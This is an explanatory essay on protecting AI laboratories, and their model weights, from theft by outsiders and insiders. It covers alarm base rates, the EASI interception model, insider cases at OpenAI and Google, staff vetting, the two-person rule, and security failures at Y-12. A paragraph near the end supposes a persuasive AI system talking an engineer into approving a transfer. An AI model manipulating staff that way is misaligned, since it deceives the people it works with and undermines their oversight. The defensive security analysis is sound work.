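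Over the year, the guards will stop about 5,000 innocent people and have an 80 per cent chance of stopping the thief once. On average there are 0.8 true alarms for every 5,000 false ones, so any particular alarm has about a 1 in 6,250 chance of being real.

The check is useful because an alarm raises the chance that the flagged person is the thief from 1 in 500,000 to 1 in 6,250. But the guard gets about 14 alarms a day, and on average a real one comes only about once every 15 months, so what he is looking for is almost never in the bag he opens. Players of the airport game mostly missed targets that appeared in fewer than 1 in 667 searches, and the guard's target appears in only 1 in 6,250.

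Making the check more sensitive hardly changes this. If it caught every thief, there would be 1 true alarm for every 5,000 false ones instead of 0.8. Reducing false alarms helps much more. Suppose a second, different check, such as scanning the bag's contents against the list of registered drives, clears 99 per cent of the innocent people flagged by the first check and still flags 90 per cent of the thieves. About 50 false alarms a year remain, roughly one a week, which a guard can take seriously and investigate. However, the two checks together catch 72 per cent of thieves, compared with 80 per cent for the first check alone.

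A laboratory can also search fewer people. If only 20,000 of the exits are from rooms where someone could get at the weights, using the original check only there would produce 200 false alarms a year. This works only if no one can take the drive out by an unchecked route.

Raising the alarm threshold can make false alarms less of an annoyance by cutting their rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, but it usually means that the check also catches fewer thieves. Because there are so few thieves, only covert tests would reveal the decline.

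### Whether the guards arrive in time

In the 1970s Sandia Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, developed Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption (EASI), a method for calculating whether guards will reach an intruder in time. Bennett (1977), in *EASI*, presented it as simple enough for a programmable pocket calculator.

The analyst picks one route an intruder might take and breaks it into tasks, such as climbing a fence, crossing a yard and forcing a door. The analyst gives each task an average time and, if there is a sensor, a probability of detection. The analyst also needs the guards' response time and the chance that an alarm reaches them. The result is the probability of interruption, which *PC-EASI. Adversary Sequence Interruption Model* defines as the probability that guards arrive before the intruder finishes.

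For a single sensor, the calculation is

P(interruption) = P(detection) × P(the alarm reaches the guards) × P(they arrive in time)

When a site has several sensors, a detection helps the guards stop an intruder only if the intruder still needs more time than the guards take to respond.

In a hypothetical laboratory, a thief from outside wants to steal a drive from a locked cabinet. Alarms always reach the guards, and "time still needed" is measured until the thief has left the site with the drive.

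| Sensor | Chance of detection | Time the thief still needs | If guards take 300 seconds | If guards take 400 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fence | 30% | 420 seconds | In time | In time |
| Laboratory door | 80% | 330 seconds | In time | Too late |
| Cabinet | 90% | 120 seconds | Too late | Too late |

If the guards take 300 seconds to arrive, detection at either the fence or the door gives them enough time to intercept the thief. He avoids them only if he is detected at neither, which has a probability of 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, so they intercept him with a probability of 0.86. If they then win 80 per cent of encounters, the overall chance of stopping him is 0.86 × 0.8, or about 0.69.

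If the guards take 400 seconds, only detection at the fence gives them enough time to intercept the intruder. The chance of interception falls to 0.30, and the chance of stopping him to 0.24. The extra 100 seconds reduces the laboratory's protection by almost two-thirds, even though the sensors work as well as before. A response team that has to wake up and get dressed could easily lose that much time.

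The cabinet has the best sensor in the building, but the sensor makes no difference in either case. Replacing it with a perfect one would waste money, and a stronger cabinet would be a better purchase. If the cabinet took the thief 75 seconds longer to open, he would still have 405 seconds to go when he reached the laboratory door, and the figure for the slower guards would return to 0.86.

*Users Guide for EASI Graphics* (Sasser, 1978) gives an example of a nuclear site where a reliable sensor usually detects a saboteur too late. A camera outside has a 30 per cent chance of detecting him, and a sensor on the building's outer door works 97 per cent of the time. But the door sensor goes off only after he has spent three minutes breaking through. He then needs another 3.6 minutes to finish, and the guards take 4 minutes to arrive, so on average they are 24 seconds late. The plant therefore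 depends mostly on the camera. If the sensor went off when he started on the door, the guards would have more than two and a half minutes to spare.

### What the calculation leaves out

Real times vary, so the full method uses a spread as well as an average for each. A laboratory that uses only averages will tend to overestimate its chance of interception when its guards are only just fast enough. In the invented laboratory, guards who take 300 seconds beat the thief by only 30 seconds when the alarm comes from the door. Suppose the gap between the thief's time and the guards' follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 60 seconds. The guards then arrive in time after about 98 per cent of fence alarms but only 69 per cent of door alarms, and the chance of interception falls from 0.86 to 0.68.

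The calculation above also treats the sensors as independent. If the fence and door alarms both go to one operator, and he ignores alarms a fifth of the time because he has had 5,000 false ones this year, both can fail together. The chance then drops from 0.86 to 0.69, and neither figure accounts for whether the guards can stop the thief once they reach him.

EASI doesn't estimate whether the guards would defeat the intruder. Sasser assumes that the guards who arrive can at least delay the intruder until more come, so the 80 per cent has to come from another source, such as exercises. At most laboratories, whether guards can stop an intruder depends as much on their authority as on their strength. An unarmed guard may be able to stop a thief with a drive in his pocket, but only if the guard is allowed to touch him.

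The method covers one route at a time, so the laboratory has to repeat it for the roof, the loading bay and the fire exit. The laboratory is only as well protected as its weakest route, because a competent thief will look for that one. The results are also only as accurate as the detection figures used, and covert tests are a better source for those than a manufacturer's brochure.

### A thief with a valid badge

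If the thief is an employee with permission to enter the laboratory and open the cabinet, he can walk through the gate, badge in at the door and unlock the cabinet without setting off any of the three sensors, which are there to detect people who aren't allowed in. Sasser's method gives a task with no sensor a detection probability of zero. All three tasks now have that probability, so the chance of interception is also zero, even if the guards could arrive in ten seconds.

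EASI was meant to cover insiders, and Sasser's guide explicitly allows for one who reaches nuclear material and leaves with it. The arithmetic is correct for insiders too, but the 0.86 was calculated for a burglar, and it is a mistake to quote it as the laboratory's protection against theft in general.

An insider can also spread the theft over months, while the burglar has to do everything in one seven-minute run, with guards on the way if anything goes wrong. An employee can copy the file in March, hide the drive behind a ceiling tile and take it home in May, so the guards have no single deadline to meet. Cameras like those that recorded Apple's engineer wouldn't help the guards either, because a recording that nobody is watching has a detection probability of zero in EASI.

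A thief might still meet a guard at the exit search, where response time hardly matters because the guard who finds the stolen drive is already standing in front of him. But if guards search one person in twenty and find half of what people hide, the chance of catching him is 2.5 per cent. Searching everyone would raise it to 50 per cent, but would also cause a queue and many false alarms.

To do better, the laboratory needs alarms triggered by what a person does, whether or not he is allowed to be there, such as a radio-tag reader at the laboratory door. Suppose the reader detects a drive leaving without a pass 60 per cent of the time. If the employee still needs 330 seconds to get off the site and the guards take 300 seconds to respond, they have a 0.60 chance of reaching him. But an employee may well know about the reader and wrap the drive in foil.

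## People who already have permission to be inside

An employee who comes to work to steal something passes every identity check, because his badge is his own and his name is on the access list. One engineer took a robot's arm from T-Mobile this way, and another took a server from Apple.

A laboratory needs measures that work against people it has already let in. It can vet the people it hires, limit what each of them can reach, stop them working alone, watch for odd behaviour, search its rooms and cancel access promptly. Two recent cases at AI companies involved most of these measures, though only one has reached a verdict.

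### A recorder behind the television

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national, joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025. In October 2026 federal prosecutors charged him with using a hidden device to intercept conversations at one of the company's San Francisco offices. He has pleaded not guilty, and the charge is unproven. The criminal complaint, as the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) and several news organisations summarise it, gives this sequence:

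- **24 to 30 September:** Someone uses a chatbot account associated with Alfozan's wife to ask how to build, test and hide an audio recorder.
- **About 28 September:** Someone plugs a thumb-sized recorder, wrapped in toilet paper, into the back of a television in an executive conference room.
- **30 September:** OpenAI staff find it.
- **5 October:** A newly added camera films Alfozan entering the room and looking behind the television. The same day, security staff open a bag he has left unattended in another room and find his wallet, his identification and a second, similar recorder.
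- **9 October:** The FBI arrests him, three days before he was due to fly to Riyadh on a one-way ticket.

CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices* reports that OpenAI dismissed the employee and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

On 19 October Judge Alex Tse refused bail because he saw a "significant" risk that Alfozan would not return to court. The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* reports that prosecutors had pointed to Alfozan's frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who had tried to recruit him for an AI project. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reports that the Saudi consulate had also offered to pay his whole bail, and that the judge compared the offer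 to a blank cheque. On 27 October a grand jury indicted Alfozan on one count of intercepting conversations about OpenAI's business.

In November prosecutors said they had found more than 160 hours of recordings on his personal laptop, including at least one meeting between OpenAI and a foreign government. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei* cites the *Financial Times* for this. But prosecutors also told the court they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. On 24 November Tse released him on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a curfew. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," he said, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*.

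Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’* reports that at the same hearing a prosecutor said investigators had found trade-secret material on Alfozan's computer. That is hard to reconcile with the earlier statement unless prosecutors think he held the material without having stolen it, or investigators found it in the days between that statement and the hearing. His trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay. He faces up to five years in prison.

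Alfozan's lawyers describe him as an over-curious tinkerer with no worse intentions. They called the allegations out of character and said that he had booked the flight in advance and had an interview for US citizenship on 6 November. Prosecutors emphasised that a Saudi military official had bought plane tickets for Alfozan's wife and baby. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report, the defence answered that the official is a relative of hers by marriage and that she left because of a visa problem. Alfozan pleaded not guilty on 6 November to the single count of intercepting conversations at OpenAI.

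The photograph and the second recorder bear on whether Alfozan planted the device, but not on whom the recordings were for. OpenAI called the device sophisticated, while the complaint identifies it as a small circuit board with a microphone that sells for $24 on Amazon, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man*. A hobbyist or a spy who wanted nothing traceable might buy one, so the device doesn't show whom the recordings were for either.

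### What caught the recorder, and what was missing

The conference room had no camera when the recorder was installed. The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* reports that cameras elsewhere had recorded Alfozan near the room nearly a dozen times in September, although he had no authority to use the room. As with Apple's footage of its engineer, the recordings became useful only once staff had a reason to look at them.

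It would be unfair to expect a guard to have spotted the pattern as it happened, because many people walk past a conference room every day. A refused badge is a much clearer signal. Only executives and their assistants could book this room, so a badge reader on its door could have admitted only them and alerted security when anyone else tried to get in.

The control that worked was a search, which found the recorder about two days after someone had installed it. The *Financial Times* described the search as a routine check, according to Antena 3. But prosecutors also allege that Alfozan recorded dozens of meetings over three weeks in September. If they are right, most of the recording happened before 28 September, and either earlier searches missed a device or he removed it beforehand.

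OpenAI then added a camera, which gave investigators their photograph. The second recorder turned up partly by luck, because its owner had left his bag behind. The company also says its own AI models helped identify him, but outsiders can't yet check this.

Hidden recorders are hard to find when searching a room. A radio scanner picks up devices that transmit, but misses a recorder that only saves sound to a memory card. A non-linear junction detector can find electronics even when they are switched off. It sends out a radio signal and detects the harmonics, or multiples of the original frequency, that semiconductors return. But a television also contains many semiconductors, so the detector responds whether or not there is a recorder behind it. Searchers can best check behind a television with a torch and a list of what should be plugged in.

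The timing of searches matters as much as the equipment. If staff search every Monday morning, an insider can install a recorder on Monday afternoon and remove it on Friday. If there is instead a 1 in 5 chance of a search each day, a recorder left in place for five days has a 67 per cent chance of being there during at least one search.

Disabling spare USB ports also helps, because a recorder plugged into a television can draw power indefinitely. A recorder that draws 100 milliamps from a 1,000 milliamp-hour battery stops after ten hours, and its owner then has to come back.

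### The Google files that left as notes

Linwei Ding was a software engineer at Google who worked on the data centres that train and run its AI models. A federal indictment from March 2024 describes how he took the company's files. For about a year from May 2022, he copied text from them into the Notes app on his company laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those to a personal Google account. The copies no longer looked like the originals, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

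A limit on outgoing data would hardly slow an insider stealing documents. A thousand one-megabyte PDFs add up to one gigabyte, which takes about 13 minutes to send at 10 megabits per second. Because documents are so small, a laboratory has to control who can open them and where they can be sent.

In December 2023 Google noticed Ding uploading more files while he was in China. He told an investigator that he had wanted a record of his work, and signed a statement saying he had deleted the files. He resigned later that month. Google then learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of his own AI company. It searched his network history only after that, and found the year of earlier uploads.

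Camera footage showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the entrance to his building on three days that December, while Ding was away. According to the indictment, the colleague said Ding had asked him to do it so that Ding would seem to be in the office. The colleague may have thought it a harmless favour. A fingerprint check would have prevented it, and so would an alert when someone's badge is scanned at a Californian office while his laptop is connecting from China.

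A jury convicted Ding in January 2026. He took thousands of pages of confidential information about Google's AI, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article republished by Mint.

### Five levels of vetting

The draft SL5 standard from Thiergart and colleagues sorts staff into five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, according to their access to the most capable models and critical infrastructure. Checks and obligations become stricter towards the top:

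| | SenL-1 | SenL-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Baseline checks | Verified interviews with the person and with references |
| Monitoring | Periodic criminal-record checks and account audits | Intensive monitoring of work on restricted systems |
| Obligations | Standard non-disclosure agreement | Special rules for custodians, and restrictions after leaving |
| Red Zones | Only with an escort | Without an escort, but never alone |

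SenL-4 staff go through interviews too. A separate document defines the levels in detail.

An interviewer can compare an applicant's account with those of former colleagues, and may uncover a false name, an invented job or a second employer. This works best against amateurs, because a state that prepares a candidate for years can provide a genuine degree and real references.

Vetting also does little to predict what a person will do later. Aviv Nahum told the *Wall Street Journal* that checking someone's identity and then trusting him misses threats that develop over time. Nahum's company sells software for detecting insiders, so he has a commercial interest in this view, but Ding's case supports it. Google hired Ding in 2019, three years before the uploads began, so even an excellent interviewer might have found nothing.

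Thiergart and colleagues say their scheme is the closest that private companies can feasibly come to government clearances, but concede that it may not be enough for SL5. They suggest that laboratories may need classified contracts, information from the government or new legal powers. A company can't search intelligence files for an applicant's name, and US law stops most private employers from using lie detectors. An applicant who lies to an employer also usually risks only the job, whereas lying on a government clearance form is a crime.

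Even government vetting sometimes fails. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two lie-detector tests while selling secrets to Moscow. Government help would make it harder to place a spy in a laboratory, but the laboratory would still need to plan for one.

### Vetting staff from abroad

Some US officials want laboratories to be warier of foreign staff. They argue that a foreign government can put pressure on an employee's relatives at home or appeal to the employee's loyalty. China's 2017 intelligence law requires citizens to support the state's intelligence work. Mint reports that Trump administration officials have called the employment of Chinese nationals at AI companies a vulnerability and alleged that some share secrets with Beijing. There is a precedent at Twitter involving Saudi Arabia. In 2022 a jury found Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, guilty of spying for the kingdom.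 A second man accused in that case left the United States before prosecutors could charge him.

The first objection is that such a policy is unfair, since almost everyone it affects has done nothing wrong. In 2018 the US Department of Justice began the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage. Its prosecutors charged Gang Chen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with hiding ties to China, and dropped the case a year later. The department ended the initiative in February 2022, after acknowledging that the programme had created a perception of bias.

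Laboratories that turned away foreign researchers would also lose people they need. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google employ many foreign nationals, and much of the world's top AI talent comes from China. The researchers turned away would take their skills and knowledge elsewhere, some to competitors and others to their home countries.

Nationality is also a poor predictor. Suppose a laboratory employs 3,000 people, 600 of them from a country it considers a security risk, and that 5 in 1,000 of those 600 would pass on secrets, compared with 1 in 1,000 of everyone else. These rates are invented, and the fivefold difference generously favours the case for excluding the group. On average there would be 3 insiders among the 600 and 2.4 among the rest. By dismissing the whole group, the laboratory would lose 597 honest people and keep 44 per cent of its insiders. The foreign state could also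 start recruiting from the remaining staff, as Moscow did with Ames, who was born in Wisconsin.

The security argument for screening staff by nationality is strongest for the few people who look after the weights. If a laboratory had only twenty such posts, it could turn away many good candidates and still fill them. It could also interview every candidate at length, which would leave little need to rely on a passport. It could ask all of them about outside income, contact with foreign officials and anyone who might have a hold over them. A US-born engineer negotiating with a foreign investor should have to answer the same questions.

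Staff whose relatives are within reach of a hostile government also need to be able to report a threat without losing their jobs. If a laboratory treats them as suspects from the start, they have good reason to keep quiet.

### Access only to what the job needs

An employee can't leak a document they can't open, so the risk of a leak depends heavily on how many people have access. Suppose each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stealing something in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does so that year is 95 per cent if 3,000 people have access, and about 3 per cent if 30 do.

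Access lists tend to grow because people ask for access when they join a project and nobody asks them to give it up when they leave. The easiest remedy is to have permission expire unless a manager renews it, at intervals long enough that renewal doesn't become a formality.

AI assistants make it harder to guard against insiders. According to the complaint, Alfozan used a workplace tool to ask about meeting rooms, their capacities, calendars and where company leaders met. The *Financial Times* identified the tool as Codex, one of OpenAI's own products, and reported that he also asked about meetings with Saudi officials. Any one of these questions could be innocent, but an assistant that can search every calendar and chat channel can gather in a minute what would once have taken an insider weeks of asking around. An assistant should search only the information that the person using it already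 has permission to open.

### The two-person rule

Under the two-person rule, nobody enters a sensitive area or performs a critical action alone. The SL5 draft applies the rule to Red Zones and to opening the weights. The second person must be able to see and understand what the first is doing, and must feel free to object. A junior engineer paired with her own manager may not feel free to object.

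If 1 person in 1,000 is corrupt, both members of a random pair will be corrupt about once in a million pairings. That figure doesn't apply if the thief can choose his partner. Ding found a colleague willing to scan his badge, and a friend might as easily agree to stop watching him for ten minutes. The pairs should come from a rota that staff can't change among themselves.

The US government guidance that Thiergart and colleagues build on also recommends rotation to reduce collusion. Rotation helps less in a small team. Twenty custodians can form 190 pairs, so if the rota draws one pair at random each day, two conspirators can simply wait to be paired, which will happen about twice a year.

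The two-person rule is also expensive. Keeping two people in a room around the clock takes 336 hours of work a week, which requires more than eight full-time staff before holidays and illness. A laboratory can save most of that by leaving the room empty and locked at night, if the machines can run unattended and two people can get there quickly when one breaks.

### Strangers at the playground

Many insiders start out as ordinary employees and are then recruited. In one OpenAI training scenario, a spy with a child befriends an employee at a San Francisco playground and asks about work. Mint reports that the company also warns staff about offers of money, eavesdroppers in cafés and agents who use romance to get close to a target. Employees at Anthropic and Google have received similar warnings.

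OpenAI advises staff not to wear the company's logo outside the office, to use privacy screens on public transport, and to wipe whiteboards in case someone has recruited a cleaner. These habits take almost no effort and remove the easiest way for a recruiter to find a target.

Training is useful mainly because it may lead a loyal employee to report an odd conversation. It won't stop one who has already decided to steal. A report could warn the laboratory that someone is also approaching the employee's colleagues. Reporting has to be quick and must not get the employee into trouble, even if he has already said too much. A laboratory could test this by having an actor approach consenting volunteers at some point in the year and counting how many report it.

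A persuasive AI system could also influence staff, perhaps by talking an engineer into approving a transfer. In a 900-person experiment that Salvi and colleagues published in 2025, GPT-4 was given a few personal details about its opponents. It was more persuasive than human debaters in 64 per cent of the debates where the two were not equally persuasive. However, the debates were about public issues, not about breaking an employer's rules.

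### Monitoring

The SL5 draft calls for an insider threat team drawn from information security, personnel security, physical security, human resources and legal. This mix helps because each department tends to hold only part of the evidence. In Ding's case, door records showed him in California while his uploads came from China, and each record looked normal on its own.

The government guidance also recommends using personnel records, because disgruntlement and conflicts with colleagues precede some insider crimes. It warns that this raises serious privacy concerns. At an AI laboratory, an employee may also be unhappy because he thinks the company is being reckless. If complaining about safety puts someone on a watch list, people will stop complaining, and the laboratory will lose some of its best warnings.

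Monitoring what people do with protected files is fairer and more informative than monitoring their mood. Useful alerts include a badge used while its owner is on leave, a sudden burst of downloads, and large amounts of text moved from a protected document into a personal app. When several occur together, the security team can suspend the employee's access while it investigates. It should tell the employee why, and restore access quickly if there is an innocent explanation, as there usually will be.

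### When someone leaves

AI researchers change employers often. OpenAI and Apple have been in litigation over claims that departing employees took confidential files, and xAI has sued an engineer who went to OpenAI, according to Mint.

On an employee's last day, the laboratory has to cancel his badge and accounts and collect his devices. It also has to find the credentials he created for automated programs, since these may keep working after his account has closed, and change any passwords he shared with colleagues. If the laboratory is dismissing him, it should do all this during the meeting where it tells him.

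Cancelling a leaver's access does nothing about files they have already copied, and people who plan to take files usually do it before they resign. The laboratory therefore needs to review the leaver's past activity. For anyone with access to the most valuable material, the review should cover the whole period of that access. Ding resigned in late December 2023, so a 90-day review would have caught his uploads that month but missed the main series, which had ended in the spring.

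No review can erase what departing staff remember. The SL5 draft includes post-employment restrictions for its highest level, but California generally doesn't enforce non-compete agreements. A laboratory there can still enforce confidentiality agreements with former staff. It can also offer a departing custodian several months' pay to stay at home before starting another job, so that some of what they know is out of date by then.

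## Why organisations let their safeguards decay

Cameras break, access lists fill up with people who have left, and guards stop believing alarms. An organisation has to keep fixing these problems, even though in most years nobody tries to steal anything. The Y-12 National Security Complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which stores highly enriched uranium for US nuclear weapons, failed to do this, and its failure is unusually well documented. Y-12 planned to spend about $150 million on security in 2012 and had long had a reputation as one of the most secure sites in the country.

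Early on 28 July 2012, three anti-nuclear activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through three fences at the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee and reached the building that holds its uranium. They spray-painted slogans on the building, splashed it with human blood and beat on the wall with a hammer. All the layers of security outside the walls failed on the same night, against people who had no inside help and wanted to be noticed. The activists never got inside, so the case doesn't show that a thief could have taken uranium.

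### Alarms that nobody checked

The US Department of Energy (DOE) owns Y-12, and its Office of Inspector General began an inquiry within days. According to the office's *Inquiry into the Security Breach* (2012), the sensors worked and guards knew at once that several alarms had gone off around the uranium building, but nobody promptly sent an officer to look.

A guard posted next to where the intruders got in checked with a camera that he could swivel and zoom. The rules allowed only fixed cameras for this, because an intruder can watch a moving camera and dodge it. His camera picked up the intruders as they broke through, but he missed them. Another guard silenced a local alarm without looking outside. Guards who heard the hammering thought it was maintenance work.

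The officer who eventually drove up didn't notice the three until they walked over to his car and surrendered. He didn't draw his weapon, and he let them wander about and take things out of their backpacks until a supervisor arrived and took charge.

These guards performed badly, but they also worked with equipment that other people had left broken. A fixed camera covering the area had been out of service for about six months. Another feature of the detection system had also failed, and nobody knew when, because the periodic tests checked only that each device was sending a signal. One guard said they would have caught the intruders before the innermost fence if this feature had been working.

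Y-12 rated its cameras "security significant" rather than "critical", so repairs could wait. Pantex, a similar weapons plant in Texas, rated its own critical. The Energy Department required sites to begin repairing critical equipment within 24 hours, but the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department that runs the weapons plants, set no deadline in its policy. Y-12's maintenance workers were also installing an $85 million package of new security technology without extra staff, and the repairs piled up.

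When a device was broken, the plant sent a guard to look instead. This is sensible for a day or two, but federal officials told the Inspector General that they couldn't press for repairs while a guard was filling in, and one said that cost could make the arrangement permanent. The plant was also cutting back these guards. After being told in December 2011 to plan for less money, the guard company dropped its nightly interior patrols and reduced the roving ones.

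Y-12's new detection system made matters worse. It had been setting off ten times as many false alarms as the old one, according to the nuclear security scholars Bunn and Sagan (2014) in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*. At an imaginary site with 10 false alarms a night, a guard who needed ten minutes to check each one on foot would spend 100 minutes on them. With 100 false alarms, he would need nearly 17 hours in an eight-hour shift. He would have to ignore some, and after a few weeks he would probably ignore most.

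### Who was responsible for the fence

The company that operated Y-12 maintained the cameras and sensors. A different company, then called WSI Oak Ridge and formerly Wackenhut, supplied the guards under its own contract with the government. NNSA officials oversaw both.

This split had caused trouble before. In 2006 the Inspector General found that the gun ports in 90 new concrete barriers at Y-12 were too small for the sights on the guards' weapons. The guard company could have sent the operator the right measurements before construction, but hadn't. Before the 2012 intrusion, the guard company raised a large number of concerns about the new security technology and recommended delaying some of it. The operator's project manager classed many of them as enhancements to be made later, and afterwards couldn't say exactly how many concerns his staff had dealt with before the break-in.

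Managers and federal officials received a daily list of degraded equipment, but nobody worked out the combined effect of the faults. A broken camera, an alarm prone to false alerts and a cancelled patrol each look tolerable on a list, but if all three affect the same stretch of fence, the guards can learn very little from an alarm there.

The parties also disagreed about the hammering. Guards told the Inspector General that maintenance workers often arrived after dark without warning, but the plant's shift office said there was an approval process that included the guard company. The Inspector General couldn't reconcile the two accounts.

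None of this reached senior NNSA officials, because the quarterly security reports relied on the contractors' self-assessments. The officials thought Y-12 was one of the better sites. A review in May 2012 had even found a high probability of detecting intruders, but it covered only the alarm system, which did go off during the break-in.

The repairs came quickly afterwards. Y-12 reclassified its cameras as critical within 24 hours, and NNSA put the guards under the operator's control. One of the repaired cameras broke again within days. In 2015 the Inspector General found that the site had spent more than $50 million on upgrades but still did not have the integrated security and access control system that NNSA had ordered, according to *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades* by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO). POGO is a watchdog group that campaigns on such failures, but it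 quotes the finding directly.

### Tests with the answers attached

Y-12 tested its guards in mock attacks that cost $50,000 to $85,000 each. Because of the expense, the plant simulated most scenarios on a computer and checked a few with live exercises. Before an exercise on 26 June 2003, simulations had predicted that the defenders would decisively lose two of the four attacks. They won all four, which made the site manager suspicious.

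The manager was right to be suspicious. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) confirmed that two of the participating guards had watched the computer simulations of all four attacks the day before. Both denied that this affected their actions, but the Inspector General considered the results tainted. If the manager had not questioned the results, the plant might have concluded that its simulations were too pessimistic.

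Several current and former guards said that, since the mid-1980s, managers had told guards which building and wall the mock attackers would choose, parked trucks where defenders could use them as cover, and kept extra armed staff on standby. Some guards had reportedly covered the sensors on their laser-tag gear with tape, mud or Vaseline so that hits would not register.

The evidence for this longer pattern is weaker than the evidence for the 2003 test. The Inspector General found the guards credible but found no documents that supported or contradicted their accounts. Two employees named by witnesses denied the allegations and said that training naturally focused on the most vulnerable buildings, which the tests also targeted. But the company had acknowledged using standby staff in past exercises. Unlike the Inspector General, Bunn and Sagan treat the whole pattern as established cheating.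 They add that the guard force had collected $2.2 million in bonuses for its performance in such exercises, which would at least suggest a motive.

A security test leaked to the guards again a month after the 2012 break-in, while inspectors were on site. On the night of 29 August, an inspector found a copy of the next day's written test, with answers, in the patrol car of the guard official escorting him. According to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012), the inspectors had emailed the test to the plant's operator so that it could be checked for accuracy. The operator forwarded it to the guard company, where supervisors began handing it out as a study aid.

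The header read "Y-12 Protective Force Test Key", according to the local news site Oak Ridge Today. Supervisors claimed not to have noticed it, but the Inspector General didn't believe them. NNSA blamed a contractor official who had abused his position of trust. The Inspector General thought the deeper cause was that federal staff at the site didn't know enough about guarding to check the test questions themselves, so somebody had to show the questions to the company being tested. The guard company later lost its contract at Y-12.

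Training records were also unreliable. In 2005, the DOE Office of Inspector General reported that some guards in Oak Ridge had signed attendance sheets for training they never received. The company argued that meeting the department's qualification requirements mattered more than hours of training.

A laboratory that runs covert tests can avoid most of these problems cheaply. Someone outside the guards' chain of command should choose the date, the hidden object and the person carrying it, and tell as few people as possible. Nobody's bonus should depend on the result. It's also worth investigating a result that seems too good, as the site manager at Y-12 did.

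### Why more guards can mean less security

Scott Sagan's 2004 article *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* warns that adding guards can make security worse. He wrote it when experts were urging Congress to put more guards at US nuclear sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Organisations tend to hire more guards after a break-in because leaders have to show that they are doing something, and extra guards are easy to see.

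The usual argument for adding guards assumes that they fail independently. If each guard misses 20 per cent of thieves, two independent guards will both miss 4 per cent, and three will all miss 0.8 per cent. But guards can also fail from a common cause, as at Peach Bottom. A broken camera or a story that fools everyone can make them all miss the same thief.

Engineers have a simple way to estimate the effect. If *q* is each guard's chance of missing a thief and a fraction *β* of the misses have a shared cause, then the chance that all *n* guards miss him is roughly

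P(all miss) = *βq* + ((1 − *β*)*q*)^*n*

The table uses two invented figures, a miss rate of 20 per cent and a shared cause for a quarter of the misses.

| Number of guards | All miss, if independent | All miss, if a quarter of misses share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 7.3% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 5.3% |

If the guards' failures share a cause, even a hundred guards would miss 5 per cent of thieves. To miss fewer, the laboratory has to remove that cause, for instance by repairing the camera.

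The formula leaves out how people's behaviour changes when they share a task. A guard who knows that a colleague will check the bag after him may look less carefully, which Sagan calls social shirking. If adding a second guard raises each one's miss rate from 20 to 45 per cent, the pair together miss about 20 per cent, so the laboratory pays for two guards and gets no more protection than one gave. Managers can relax too. If they double the guards and then feel safe enough to keep the weights on twice as many machines, the laboratory may end up worse off.

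Every new guard is also a potential insider, with keys, knowledge of the patrols and a reason to be in the building at night. If each guard has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being corrupt, a force of 50 has a 4.9 per cent chance of including at least one corrupt guard, and a force of 100 has a 9.5 per cent chance. In one database that Bunn and Sagan cite, guards committed 41 per cent of the insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites. Such sites may employ many guards, so this doesn't show that guards are less honest than other employees, but it does mean that a laboratory should vet and watch them at least as carefully as its researchers.

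It is unclear how often extra guards backfire. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan simulated adding guards to a simplified security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms, including shared failures. The simulation tests Sagan's logic but isn't evidence about real guards, because its results follow from its assumptions. The covert tests of real guards described earlier didn't compare small forces with large ones.

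### Layers that differ in kind

Sagan's argument concerns adding more safeguards of the same kind. Safeguards that work in different ways are less likely to fail together, and Bunn and Sagan themselves recommend such "defence in depth". The two guards in the table together miss 7.3 per cent of thieves. Adding a third guard lowers this to 5.3 per cent. Adding a radio-tag reader instead would lower it to 2.9 per cent, even if the reader alone missed 40 per cent, twice as many as any one guard, provided that its misses were independent of the guards'.

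Security at the Y-12 plant failed because its layers, though very different, depended on one another. The plant had fences, sensors, cameras and armed guards. The guards needed the cameras to find out what had set off the sensors, and the cameras needed repairs from maintenance workers who were busy installing new equipment. The false alarms then made the guards less vigilant. As well as counting its layers, a laboratory should check how many of them would stop working if any one thing they rely on failed.

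A laboratory's network has the same weakness. If door readers, cameras and alerts for unusual data transfers all use one server for their logins, a fault or an intruder on that server can disable all three safeguards.

### Ten assumptions that failed

Bunn and Sagan collected cases from nuclear sites, armies, banks and spy agencies and drew ten lessons from them. Most of the lessons are about false assumptions that managers make.

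Several of the reasons concern trust. Managers like to think that disloyalty happens elsewhere. In 1984, after the Indian prime minister, Indira Gandhi, ordered an attack on Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple, officials suggested moving her Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter of her compound. She refused for political reasons, and two of the bodyguards killed her that October. The case is awkward because moving guards on account of their religion has the same faults as screening researchers by nationality. But one of the killers was her personal favourite, and the more useful lesson is that nobody should be exempt from checks because the boss likes them.

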